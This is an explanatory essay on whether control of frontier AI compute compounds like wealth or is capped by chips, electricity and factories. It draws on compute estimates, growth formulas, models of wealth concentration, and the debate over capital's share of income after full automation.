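# Does control of AI capability compound like capital, or do physical inputs limit it?

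## What it means for an advantage in AI to compound or to be limited

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Frontier labs are the few organisations that train such models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Training takes enormous quantities of specialised chips and electricity. Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion in 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

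A large fortune can grow faster than a small one, because its owner can save a larger share of the income and get access to better investments. When that happens, its share of total wealth rises. A lead in AI may compound in a similar way, since better models bring in more revenue, which can buy more chips, which help make better models. Or the leader may run into shortages of electricity, chips and factories that money can't fix quickly, and have to wait like everyone else. Part of the disagreement arises because "control", "lead" and "limit" each have more than one meaning here, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

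### From electricity to a trained model

The basic input to a frontier model is compute, the processing capacity of AI chips that are installed, powered and usable. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips with the capacity of about 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia processor. Epoch AI estimates that only about 16 million H100s' worth was running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

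Chips differ in speed, so the H100 serves as a common unit. To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the chip's peak rate of simple 8-bit operations by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures peak speed, and chips can run slower than that on real models.

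Chips also need fast networking, storage and power equipment around them, and few firms can make the chips. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* quotes Daswin De Silva, an AI professor at La Trobe University, as saying that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has "almost a monopoly". Most of the finished chips go to hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* defines the US hyperscalers as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

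A lab then uses compute in two ways. It trains models, which includes a great deal of experimentation before any final training run, and it runs finished models to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference. Training also takes data and skilled researchers, and the developer pays for all of it before anyone knows what the model will earn. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives this as one reason why the capability ends up in few hands.

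In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which more capable AI brings in revenue from users, the revenue buys chips and data, and these make the AI more capable. They think this loop is plainly already at work inside single firms. But outside investors still pay for most of what the labs spend, so for now the loop depends largely on how much investors expect a better model to earn.

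Compute gets the most attention of all these inputs, and some evidence justifies this. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of what drives model performance, attributes progress at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute.

### Owning, renting and directing

In May 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre that xAI had built to train its own model, Grok. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), the lease covered more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips.

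SpaceX owns those chips and rents them to Anthropic, which decides what to train on them and which customers to serve. It is unclear whether SpaceX also has a say in what Anthropic's models do. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The press release contained no such clause, and it is unclear whether the contract does, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026).

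Controlling AI may mean owning compute, renting it, or deciding what the best models are for. A company often has one of these kinds of control without the others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, while the five American hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Even a lab with a rich parent company doesn't get all of the parent's compute. Google assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems.

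A lab that rents capacity gets reserved chips, bandwidth and storage only for the length of the contract, usually with no claim on the building. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, put the chance that the Colossus deal would survive two years at 80%. A lab's models can also run on machines that the lab does not rent. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on machines that OpenAI does not operate, and OpenAI receives part of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that counting those machines would raise OpenAI's compute by around a quarter.

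A lab that owns almost no chips can still control the best models, because it holds the trained models and decides who may use them, at what price and under which restrictions. A hyperscaler cannot run a model it does not have, however many processors it owns. But it can decline to renew the lab's lease on chips, which is a serious threat in a shortage.

### When a lead compounds

An actor's level is how much AI capability it has, and its share is its fraction of the total. An advantage compounds when the lead itself makes the leader grow faster than its rivals, so that its share rises.

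If one developer has 100 units of compute, another has 50, and both triple their compute every year, they will have 2,700 and 1,350 units after three years. The gap grows from 50 units to 1,350, but the ratio stays at 2 to 1 and the larger developer still holds two thirds of the total. If the leader instead quadruples its compute each year while the other triples, they will have 6,400 and 1,350 units after three years. The ratio grows by a third each year, reaching about 4.7 to 1, and the leader's share rises from 67% to 83%. A lead can disappear just as fast. If the smaller developer quadruples its compute each year while the larger one triples, the smaller is ahead by the third year, with 3,200 units to 2,700.

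These multipliers are close to real ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and that the world's total roughly tripled in 2025.

Faster growth alone does not prove that anything is compounding. A leader can outgrow its rivals for a few years because it found a generous investor, and the investor can leave. For an advantage to compound, size has to raise the growth rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, contains a formula with this property:

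Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Here Y₀ is the starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is always proportional to size. If k is set so that the developer with 100 units starts out growing at 20% a year, the one with 50 starts at 10%. After three years they have 250 and about 71 units, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. After four years they have 500 and about 83, or 6 to 1. At the end of the fifth year the leader's formula divides by zero. Nothing physical can follow the curve all the way to that point, so anyone who relies on it must explain what stops the growth and how far ahead the leader is by then.

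Cunningham and colleagues state the general condition as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% higher level of technology raises the amount of new progress each year by more than 1%, growth accelerates. If it raises progress by exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and if by less, growth slows. Their paper applies this to a single technology, but it also applies to two developers who follow the same curve without learning from each other. The ratio of the larger developer's level of technology to the smaller's rises if the elasticity is above one, stays constant if it is exactly one, and falls if it is less than one.

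The assumption that competitors do not learn from each other is a large one. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from the leader to others by copying, publication, sale, theft or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). It lets a laggard grow faster because it is behind. Forethought considers several objections to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others, and finds only diffusion fairly convincing.

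### A limit on the total and a limit on one share

A shortage of chips or electricity caps how much compute everyone together can have at a given date. It does not necessarily keep one company from dominating, though people often conclude that it does.

Suppose the world's power supply and chip factories can support only 150 units, and the two developers use all of them, 100 and 50. If the richer one outbids the other for 30 units, they end up with 130 and 20. The ratio rises from 2:1 to 6.5:1, while the total stays the same. Scarcity may even help the richer developer, since the other cannot build more units of its own. Conversely, if rivals can copy every advance within months, the total can keep growing for decades without any developer's share rising for long.

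An advantage in compute can compound for a while before the world's supply limits it. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, the top two labs together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they have few competitors left to outgrow, and their compute can increase only about as fast as the world can make chips and house them. Until then, their share depends on how scarce chips are allocated. Auctions favour the buyers with the most money, while contracts signed years ahead favour those that planned best. The large technology companies order Nvidia's chips years in advance.

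A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits output no matter how much of the other inputs is available. An input is non-fungible if money or other inputs cannot quickly replace it. The definition includes "quickly" because almost any factory can be duplicated with enough years and money. Whether an input can be replaced also depends on who is buying, since one company can often buy from another, at a price, capacity that the industry as a whole cannot quickly add. Nobody could have built and powered a second Colossus 1 in the month that Anthropic had to wait for its capacity, but Anthropic got the chips by renting the existing one. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

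### How much a scarce input holds back the rest

How severe a bottleneck is depends on how well other inputs can replace the scarce one. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how much firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is 0.7 and compute becomes 10% more expensive relative to researchers, firms use about 7% less compute per researcher. Because this reduction is smaller than the price rise, compute takes up a larger share of the budget. If the elasticity were above one, its share would shrink.

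Inputs are gross complements if their elasticity of substitution is below one and gross substitutes if it is above one. Trammell illustrates complements in *Capital in the 22nd Century* with hammers and hands. A third hammer does little for a worker with two hands, and hands become more valuable as hammers become plentiful. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had at their disposal in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

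The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula turns this into numbers. With equal weights on two inputs K and L, output Y is

Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with elasticity of substitution σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

In one application to AI research, K is compute, L is the amount of research labour done by people or by AI, and Y is the speed at which AI software improves. If K and L are both set to 1 to represent today's levels, Y is also 1. If research labour then grows without limit while compute stays fixed, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches ½ raised to the power 1/ρ. For ρ = −0.2, an elasticity of about 0.83, this limit is 2 to the power 5, so unlimited research labour with today's compute would make software improve 32 times as fast. For ρ = −0.4, an elasticity of about 0.71, the limit is 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7 times as fast. Jones and Tonetti use the same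 property in a model of the whole economy, where the elasticity across tasks is below one, so total production stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

| Elasticity of substitution | ρ | Output when L grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 0 (limiting case) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
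| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small changes in inputs barely show whether output has a ceiling. Doubling L raises output 1.38-fold at an elasticity of 0.71 and 1.41-fold at an elasticity of one, but as L keeps growing, output stays below six times its starting level in the first case and has no ceiling in the second. This makes it hard to rely on the 0.71, which comes from an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* points out that such studies often observe inputs whose ratio varies only about twofold, while applying them to AI research means extrapolating over several powers of ten.

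The ceiling also depends on the weights. Using equal weights is a guess that compute and research labour contribute equally to progress at the starting point. At an elasticity of 0.71, a weight of 0.3 on compute puts the ceiling at about 20, and a weight of 0.7 puts it at about 2.4. The formula is useful for showing how a fixed input affects growth, but the particular numbers are much less reliable.

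The ceiling is also proportional to the fixed input. If the developers with 100 and 50 units of compute both had unlimited AI researchers, their ceilings would be in a ratio of 2 to 1, the same as their compute. A lead in research talent, however large, would not increase this ratio, so a developer would have to take a larger share of the compute to get further ahead.

### Three positions

One view is that capital compounds. Trammell argues that once AI and robots can fully replace workers, adding machines no longer lowers the return on them, so the people who start richest and save most end up owning nearly everything. Another view is that a technical lead compounds, because AI that speeds up research and production lets whoever is ahead grow faster than the rest, as long as the rest cannot copy it. The opposing view is that physical inputs limit both kinds of advantage, because neither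 wealth nor ingenuity can do much to speed up the expansion of electricity, chips and factories. On this view, even the leading labs must eventually slow to the pace of that expansion.

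## How formal models explain the concentration of wealth

Economists and physicists have built formal models of how wealth concentrates, which give the most exact account available of what it takes for an advantage to compound. The simplest model assumes only that wealth grows by multiplication. Others add an inflow of new money, trade between owners, lasting differences in skill, sudden losses, or returns that rise with size. Each addition changes how concentrated wealth becomes, how long that takes, or whether the same people stay richest.

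### Equal chances and unequal results

Suppose many people start with 100 each and flip a fair coin once a year. Heads multiplies a person's wealth by 1.3 and tails multiplies it by 0.8, so the expected gain is 5% a year. After two years, a quarter of them have 169, half have 104 and a quarter have 64. After 20 years, the average is 265, but the median person, with ten heads and ten tails, has only 148. Although everyone has the same odds, about six people in a thousand get at least 16 heads and end up with at least 2,725 each.

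Economists call this Gibrat's rule:

W(t+1) = A(t) × W(t)

Here W is a person's wealth and A is a random factor, which comes from the same distribution for everyone. After many years the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve whose width grows with the square root of time. Burda, Wojcieszak and Zuchniak (2018), in *Dynamics of Wealth Inequality*, work out what this does to the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything:

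G = erf(σ√t / 2)

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of the yearly change in log wealth, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. In the table below, everyone starts with equal wealth and σ is 0.3, which is at the high end of estimates for individual fortunes.

| Years since everyone was equal | Gini coefficient | Median wealth as a share of the average | Share of the richest 1% |
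|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 64% | 8% |
| 50 | 0.87 | 11% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.97 | 1% | 75% |

According to *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025), the process concentrates wealth without limit, so that eventually an arbitrarily small fraction of the population holds almost all of it.

The Gini formula does not include the average growth rate, because that rate multiplies everyone's wealth by the same factor and so does not affect their shares. A shortage that slowed everyone's growth equally would therefore not change the shares that luck produces.

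### An inflow and the Pareto exponent

Pure random growth doesn't match real data very well. Real wealth distributions have a Pareto tail, in which the fraction of people richer than w falls in proportion to w^(−m). A lower exponent m means wealth is more concentrated. If the whole distribution had this shape, the richest 1% would own about 5% of the total at m = 3, 10% at m = 2 and 46% at m = 1.2.

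One way to get such a tail is to add an inflow B that does not depend on how rich a person already is, such as savings from wages:

W(t+1) = A(t) × W(t) + B(t)

This is a Kesten process, after the mathematician Harry Kesten, who analysed it in 1973. W now means wealth relative to the growing average, so A can average less than one while most people get richer in absolute terms. Troude and Sornette (2025), in *Non-Normal Eigenvector Amplification in Multi-Dimensional Kesten Processes*, set out the conditions. The average of log A must be below zero, so that a typical fortune shrinks back towards the level that the inflow supports. But A must sometimes exceed one, so that a few fortunes escape for a while. The exponent m is then the positive number that solves

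average of A^m = 1

If A is 1.2 or 0.7 with equal odds, its mean is 0.95. The average of A^m is (1.44 + 0.49)/2 = 0.965 at m = 2 and (1.728 + 0.343)/2 = 1.036 at m = 3, so the solution is about 2.6. If A is instead 1.3 or 0.6, its mean is the same, but the average of A^m is 0.95 at m = 1 and (1.69 + 0.36)/2 = 1.025 at m = 2, so the solution is about 1.8. With an inflow of 5 a year, average wealth settles at 100 in both economies. Of the people above some high level of wealth, about one in 390 has at least ten times that level in the first economy, compared with about one in 60 in the second. Wealth is more concentrated in the second economy only because returns there are more volatile.

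The tail comes from rare runs of good years. In the first economy, ten good years in a row multiply a fortune by 6.2, and the chance of such a run is 1 in 1,024. Each additional good year multiplies the fortune by another 1.2 and halves the number of people whose run lasts that long. Because wealth rises exponentially with the length of the run while the number of people falls exponentially, the tail follows a power law.

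The size of the inflow has no effect on m. Doubling B doubles everyone's long-run wealth and leaves the shares unchanged. A floor on wealth has much the same effect as an inflow, as Burda and colleagues explain, and also produces a Pareto tail.

If log A follows a bell curve, the equation has a simple solution, which *Wealth Taxation as a Drift Modification* (2026) derives in order to study taxes:

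m = 1 − 2g/σ²

Here g is the yearly growth of a fortune relative to average wealth, without the inflow. A stable distribution exists only if g is below σ²/2. At σ = 0.3, m is 1.67 if a fortune shrinks by 3% a year relative to the average, and 1.44 if it shrinks by 2%. A wider gap between the return on capital and economic growth, which the economist Thomas Piketty made famous, raises g, and a wealth tax lowers it.

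### Exchange between owners

In a Kesten process people never deal with one another. The physicists Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, let them trade:

dWᵢ/dt = ηᵢ(t)·Wᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ·Wⱼ − Σⱼ Jⱼᵢ·Wᵢ

The first term is person i's random return, with variance 2σ². The second is what others spend on i's products, and the third is what i spends on theirs. Everyone spends in proportion to their wealth, so money tends to flow from rich to poor. If everyone trades with everyone at the same rate J, the equation reduces to

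dWᵢ/dt = ηᵢ(t)·Wᵢ + J·(W̄ − Wᵢ)

where W̄ is average wealth. Each fortune moves at random while trade pulls it back towards the average. The long-run distribution has a Pareto tail with

m = 1 + J/σ²

More trade raises the exponent m, and more volatile returns lower it. With volatility of about 10% a year (σ² = 0.01), Bouchaud and Mézard find that exchanging 1% of wealth a year gives m = 2. At that rate, an individual fortune takes about 100 years to become largely independent of its starting size. In this version m always stays above one, so in a very large population no single person holds a noticeable share of the wealth.

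The result changes when people have only a few trading partners. Bouchaud and Mézard simulated a random network in which each person trades with four others on average. They found that m fell below one when J/σ² was less than about 0.3, although the formula for unrestricted trade gives m = 1.3 at 0.3. A lucky person's spending directly reaches only a few neighbours, so it takes much longer to spread through the economy.

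When m is below one, a handful of people own a large part of all wealth, however big the population, and the sum of the squared wealth shares averages 1 − m. Economists use the same sum, with shares in percentages, to measure market concentration. They call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and it runs from near 0 to 10,000 for a monopoly. An m of 0.5 corresponds to an average HHI of 5,000, the same as a market split equally between two firms. *Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network* (2012) uses a less extreme test of concentration, whether the variance of wealth becomes infinite. It also finds that on a restricted network the variance is infinite at trading rates where it would be finite under unrestricted trade.

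Bouchaud and Mézard also add taxes. A capital tax has no effect on m if nobody receives the proceeds, because it takes the same fraction from everyone. If the government shares the proceeds equally, the tax works like extra trade and raises m. When income-tax revenue is shared equally but the proceeds of the capital tax are lost, the capital tax can increase inequality, because it slows growth and so reduces the income-tax revenue people receive.

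### Lasting differences and sudden losses

Everyone has had the same prospects so far. Bernard, Bouchaud and Le Doussal (2025), in *A mean-field theory for heterogeneous random growth with redistribution*, instead give each owner a permanent growth rate, which may reflect skill or privilege. Suppose that one owner in a very large population grows 10 percentage points a year faster than the rest, and that 4% of all wealth goes into a common pool each year and comes back in equal parts. In the long run the fastest grower holds

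1 − 4/10 = 60%

of everything. The other 40% is what the pool keeps returning to everybody else. Once the pool takes more than 10% a year, the fastest grower no longer holds a noticeable share. If people differ only in luck, even a very small pool is enough to prevent such dominance in a large population.

Redistribution slows the growth of total wealth because it moves wealth away from the owner who would make it grow fastest. With the 4% pool, total wealth grows 6 percentage points a year faster than the typical owner's would alone, and with no pool it would eventually grow 10 points faster. When growth rates also fluctuate strongly from year to year, a smaller pool is enough, since bad streaks interrupt the leader's growth.

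*Partial Localization and Multifractality in Heterogeneous Population Growth with Resetting* (Bernard, Del Vecchio Del Vecchio and colleagues, 2026) adds sudden losses, which reduce an owner's wealth to almost nothing at random moments, as in a bankruptcy. An owner can recover only after a long run without another loss, and in a large population no fixed group can stay on top. When losses and redistribution are rare enough, wealth still remains very concentrated. A few owners hold a large part of the total at any one time, but others from a limited pool of fast growers keep replacing them. The HHI for a single year could therefore be the same in this economy as in one where the same owner always dominates.

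### Returns that rise with wealth

A compounding advantage, in the sense of the previous section, requires size itself to raise the growth rate. Forbes and Grosskinsky (2021), in *A Study of UK Household Wealth through Empirical Analysis*, model this by changing one term of the Kesten process:

W(t+1) = W(t) + α(t)·W(t)^γ + S(t)

S is savings, α is a random factor, and γ determines how the rate of return depends on wealth, W. The rate is the same at every level of wealth when γ = 1, and rises in proportion to W^(γ−1) when γ is above 1. The model uses γ = 1.075, because at that value British household surveys and a list of billionaires give about the same average α. The fit implies an average yearly return of about 3% on £100,000, 4.4% on £10 million and 6% on £1 billion. The hyperbolic formula in the previous section is the far more extreme case γ = 2, in which an actor twice as large grows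 at twice the percentage rate.

The exponent is uncertain. When Forbes and Grosskinsky estimated it from the survey data alone, they got 1.19, and they note that other researchers have found a plateau in the middle of the distribution where returns don't rise. Unlike the linear version, their model reproduces the two Pareto tails that British wealth seems to have, with an exponent of about 2 in the surveys and about 1 in the rich lists. They think this effect is too strong to be explained by surveys missing the very rich, as others have suggested. The starting position also matters much more in their model than in linear models. If nothing else changed, the richest household would end up with nearly everything. They don't treat this as a forecast, since they leave out inheritance, wars and trade between households.

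Rising returns also affect how quickly concentration can change. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) examines whether random growth can explain the increase in top American incomes since the 1970s. When the researchers raised the yearly variance of incomes in a standard model from 0.01 to 0.025, the top 1% share rose far more slowly than it actually had. The distribution as a whole took about 20 years to move halfway to its new shape, and the extreme top took up to 100 years.

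They found two changes that speed this up. One is type dependence, in which some people's incomes grow much faster than others' for a while. A 13-point growth advantage lasting six years on average was enough to reproduce the American data. The other is scale dependence, in which a shock raises high incomes by a larger percentage than low ones. If income equals skill to the power χ, the exponent for income is the exponent for skill divided by χ. For example, if the exponent for skill is 2.5 and χ rises from 1 to 1.25, the exponent for income falls immediately from 2.5 to 2, without any change in skill.

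The *Supplement to "The Dynamics of Inequality"* (2016) repeats the exercise for wealth and calculates a half-life of at least 26 years. It also cites Norwegian tax data that show both effects. Some people persistently earn higher returns than others at every level of wealth, and above the 95th percentile returns rise with wealth, mostly because richer people take more risk.

### What corresponds to what in AI

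None of these papers is about AI companies, so the matches below are judgement calls. "Wealth" stands for the compute an actor can use, or the capability it gets from that compute.

| Part of the model | Counterpart in AI | Effect in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Random return | Revenue and investment that a new model attracts, which the lab spends on more compute | More volatile returns mean more concentration |
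| Inflow to everyone | Venture capital and state money for new labs | Prevents endless concentration, but its size does not affect the exponent |
| Exchange | Diffusion through publication, copying, distillation and staff who change employers; leases of compute | Less concentration, especially if it reaches everyone |
| Lasting differences in growth | A better research team, a rich parent company, early contracts for chips | The fastest grower keeps a large share unless exchange is strong enough |
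| Returns that rise with size | Better models that win more customers and cheaper finance | Drift towards monopoly, and faster change |
| Sudden loss | A failed training run, a lease that ends, a new method that makes existing models obsolete | Leaders change, though concentration can stay high |

Leaked methods affect shares of capability in the same way that exchange affects shares of wealth in Bouchaud and Mézard's model, even though a buyer gives up money and a lab whose methods leak still has them. Suppose everyone gains J·W̄ a year from copying and nobody loses anything. Total capability then grows faster by J, which reduces each actor's share as much as if the actor had given up a fraction J of its capability each year. The shares therefore follow the same equation as in the wealth model. How strong diffusion is in practice is a question for later evidence.

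None of the models in the table includes a physical limit on the total. Including one would require the return to fall at the top, since a company that already holds most of the world's chips can grow only about as fast as the total. This is the opposite of the effect of γ > 1, and which effect is stronger may depend on how large the leader already is.

The small number of major actors in AI is a bigger difficulty. A Pareto exponent describes thousands or millions of owners, and nobody can estimate one from five hyperscalers and a few frontier labs. The result that unrestricted trade keeps m above one also assumes a very large population. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) reports a 2009 proof by Medo that with any finite number of agents, wealth eventually condenses even when they all trade with each other. Bernard, Bouchaud and Le Doussal put the crossover roughly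 where the natural logarithm of the number of owners equals σ²/2φ, where φ is the yearly rate of redistribution. With yearly volatility of 50% and redistribution of 5%, that is about a dozen owners, more than the number of companies that matter most in AI. The models also treat each owner's luck as independent, but when two labs bid for the same chips, one can gain only at the other's expense.

Researchers have decades of tax records and surveys for wealth but only a few years of compute estimates for frontier AI, so it's also hard to tell a lab with a lasting advantage from one that has had three good years. Rapid changes in the labs' ranking wouldn't show which it was either, because luck could cause them. Gabaix and colleagues' half-life for wealth is inversely proportional to the variance of returns. If σ were 1 instead of 0.3, which is not absurd for companies whose compute can quadruple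 in a year, the minimum half-life would fall from 26 years to a little over two, and luck alone could change the ranking within a few years.

AI assets also lose value much faster than land or shares do. If chips and models lost value at the same rate for everyone, this would cancel out of the shares, like any other common change in growth. But a new generation of models can hit the leader hardest, because it has the most invested in the old one. How much of a lead survives such a setback matters a great deal. Bernard, Del Vecchio Del Vecchio and colleagues also consider partial losses, in which an owner keeps a fraction f of its wealth, and derive an approximate threshold above which permanent dominance becomes possible again:

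f = exp(−√(a/r))

Here a is the fastest grower's advantage in yearly growth and r is the average number of losses per year. With an advantage of 20 percentage points and an average of one loss per decade, the threshold is about 24%. A lab that kept its data centres, customers and staff after its best model became obsolete might well keep more than that.

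## The case that capital ownership compounds once AI replaces labour

Models of random growth take the return on wealth as given. Whether that return holds up as owners accumulate capital depends mainly on whether machines still need people to work with them. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so without strong redistribution, inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. In December 2025 Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, once AI and robots can do people's work.

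### Why accumulation used to correct itself

Trammell and Patel start from the standard view that capital and labour have been gross complements. When a rich saver buys another machine, there are no extra workers to run it, so the return on everyone's machines falls slightly and wages rise slightly. They compare capital owners to a small group that owns all the oases in a desert. An owner who digs a new oasis gets richer, but if all the owners keep digging, the price of water eventually falls faster than the quantity rises, and most of the benefit goes to the people who drink it.

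The size of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Suppose capital earns 40% of income, the top of its historical range in rich countries, and owners double the amount of capital per worker. If the elasticity is 0.5, the return on capital relative to wages falls to a quarter of its old level, and capital's share of income drops to 25%. If the elasticity is 2, that ratio falls by only about 30%, and capital's share rises to 49%.

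This correction applies to income, but ownership can still become more concentrated. The biggest savers may hold a growing share of all machines, but if machines earn a shrinking share of national income, that concentration does little to widen income inequality. Similarly, two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because people spend so little on carrots.

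Most of the evidence supports this account of the past. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. The estimates varied a lot, mainly because the studies modelled technological change differently, but Trammell and Patel consider the finding that capital does not easily replace labour in the US robust. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average elasticity was 0.9, and it fell to 0.3 after correction for publication bias and two common choices of method.

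Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France, where both the capital stock and capital's share of income dipped in the mid-twentieth century. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, objected that Piketty had assumed a constant real price of capital, although rising prices explain most of the growth in its value relative to income. He added that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is lower when depreciation is subtracted from capital's earnings, as Piketty's argument requires. The history of economic growth also counts against Piketty. If machines could already replace workers easily, saving alone would sustain growth and every new technology could permanently raise the growth rate, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

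All these estimates come from economies in which machines needed operators. Nobody can measure the elasticity for robots that need no operators, so Trammell and Patel base their view of the future on reasoning about what full automation means.

### Returns after full automation

In an addition dated 9 January 2026, they define full automation as a situation in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People may still work, and may even earn high wages. But robots can build and run more robots, so an extra machine no longer needs a worker to run it. Returns no longer fall as capital accumulates, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Poor countries also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import equipment and know-how for underused workers.

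Today's economy is a long way from this. Patel interviewed the two economists in June 2026 for *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, where Trammell said that capital earns only about half the value of American computers and electronics once workers along the whole supply chain are counted. The essay gives no date for full automation. An addition cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted before the advances of 2026, whose combined answers put the median date just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058.

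Even if machines can do everything, people themselves remain scarce. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers someone whose satisfaction is

u = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of services that people value because a person provides them, such as a concert. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction in total. But if L stays at 1, personal services take up 12% of spending when K is 2, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10, because by then one more machine-made good is worth almost nothing.

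Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because inventors keep creating new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead they bought cars and smartphones. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks singers are the wrong comparison. He expects education, care, hospitality and therapy to keep a substantial share of the economy, because customers want a person there. When they discussed this with Patel, Trammell said it was ambiguous how full automation would affect capital's overall share, although his central prediction was still that labour's share would fall.

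Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that automation could raise capital's share of income to perhaps 70% or 80%, but doubts that it would reach 100%. Investors keep adding machines only while a new one earns at least the value it loses each year plus the return savers require. The fast progress that makes machines better substitutes for workers also makes older machines obsolete, so AI hardware can lose 30% of its value in a year, and savers may want another 3%. For capital's share to reach 100%, the return on new machines would have to stay above 33% no matter how much capital already exists. Otherwise accumulation stops and workers keep part of the income.

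The CES formula from the first section gives the level at which capital's share would settle if the number of workers and the technology stayed the same:

long-run share = s·(R/h)^(σ − 1)

Here s is capital's current share of income, R is the current yearly return on a new machine before depreciation, h is the return investors require, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If the result is 1 or more, accumulation never stops and capital's share approaches 100%. The table assumes that capital starts with 40% of income and automation has pushed the return on a new machine up to 50% a year.

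| Elasticity of substitution | Capital's long-run share if investors require 33% | If they require 13% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 78% |
| 2 | 61% | 100% |
| 3 | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

All income goes to capital if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour exceeds about 3.2 at the higher requirement, or about 1.7 at the lower one. Both thresholds are far above estimates for past economies, so Trammell and Patel's argument depends on automation raising the elasticity a great deal, and Albrecht's depends on old machines continuing to lose value quickly.

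Obsolescence may slow compounding less than Albrecht suggests. The 33% is a return per dollar, and chips become obsolete largely because next year's chips do the same work for less money. A dollar then buys more computing each year, so the return per dollar can stay high even while the return on a given amount of computing falls. In *Dos Capital*, a blog post about the debate, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour once it has already done so. That objection is fair if one assumes full automation, but Albrecht is also writing about the decades before it, when people still do some of the work.

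### Who pulls away

High returns alone don't make one owner's wealth grow faster than another's. Trammell and Patel list four conditions under which income inequality would settle at a fixed level after full automation: everyone would have to face the same tax rate, suffer no shocks to their wealth, save the same fraction of their income and earn the same return. Even then, they would expect a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, whereas the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Incomes would depend on who owns companies, and the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, while the poorer half own 1%.

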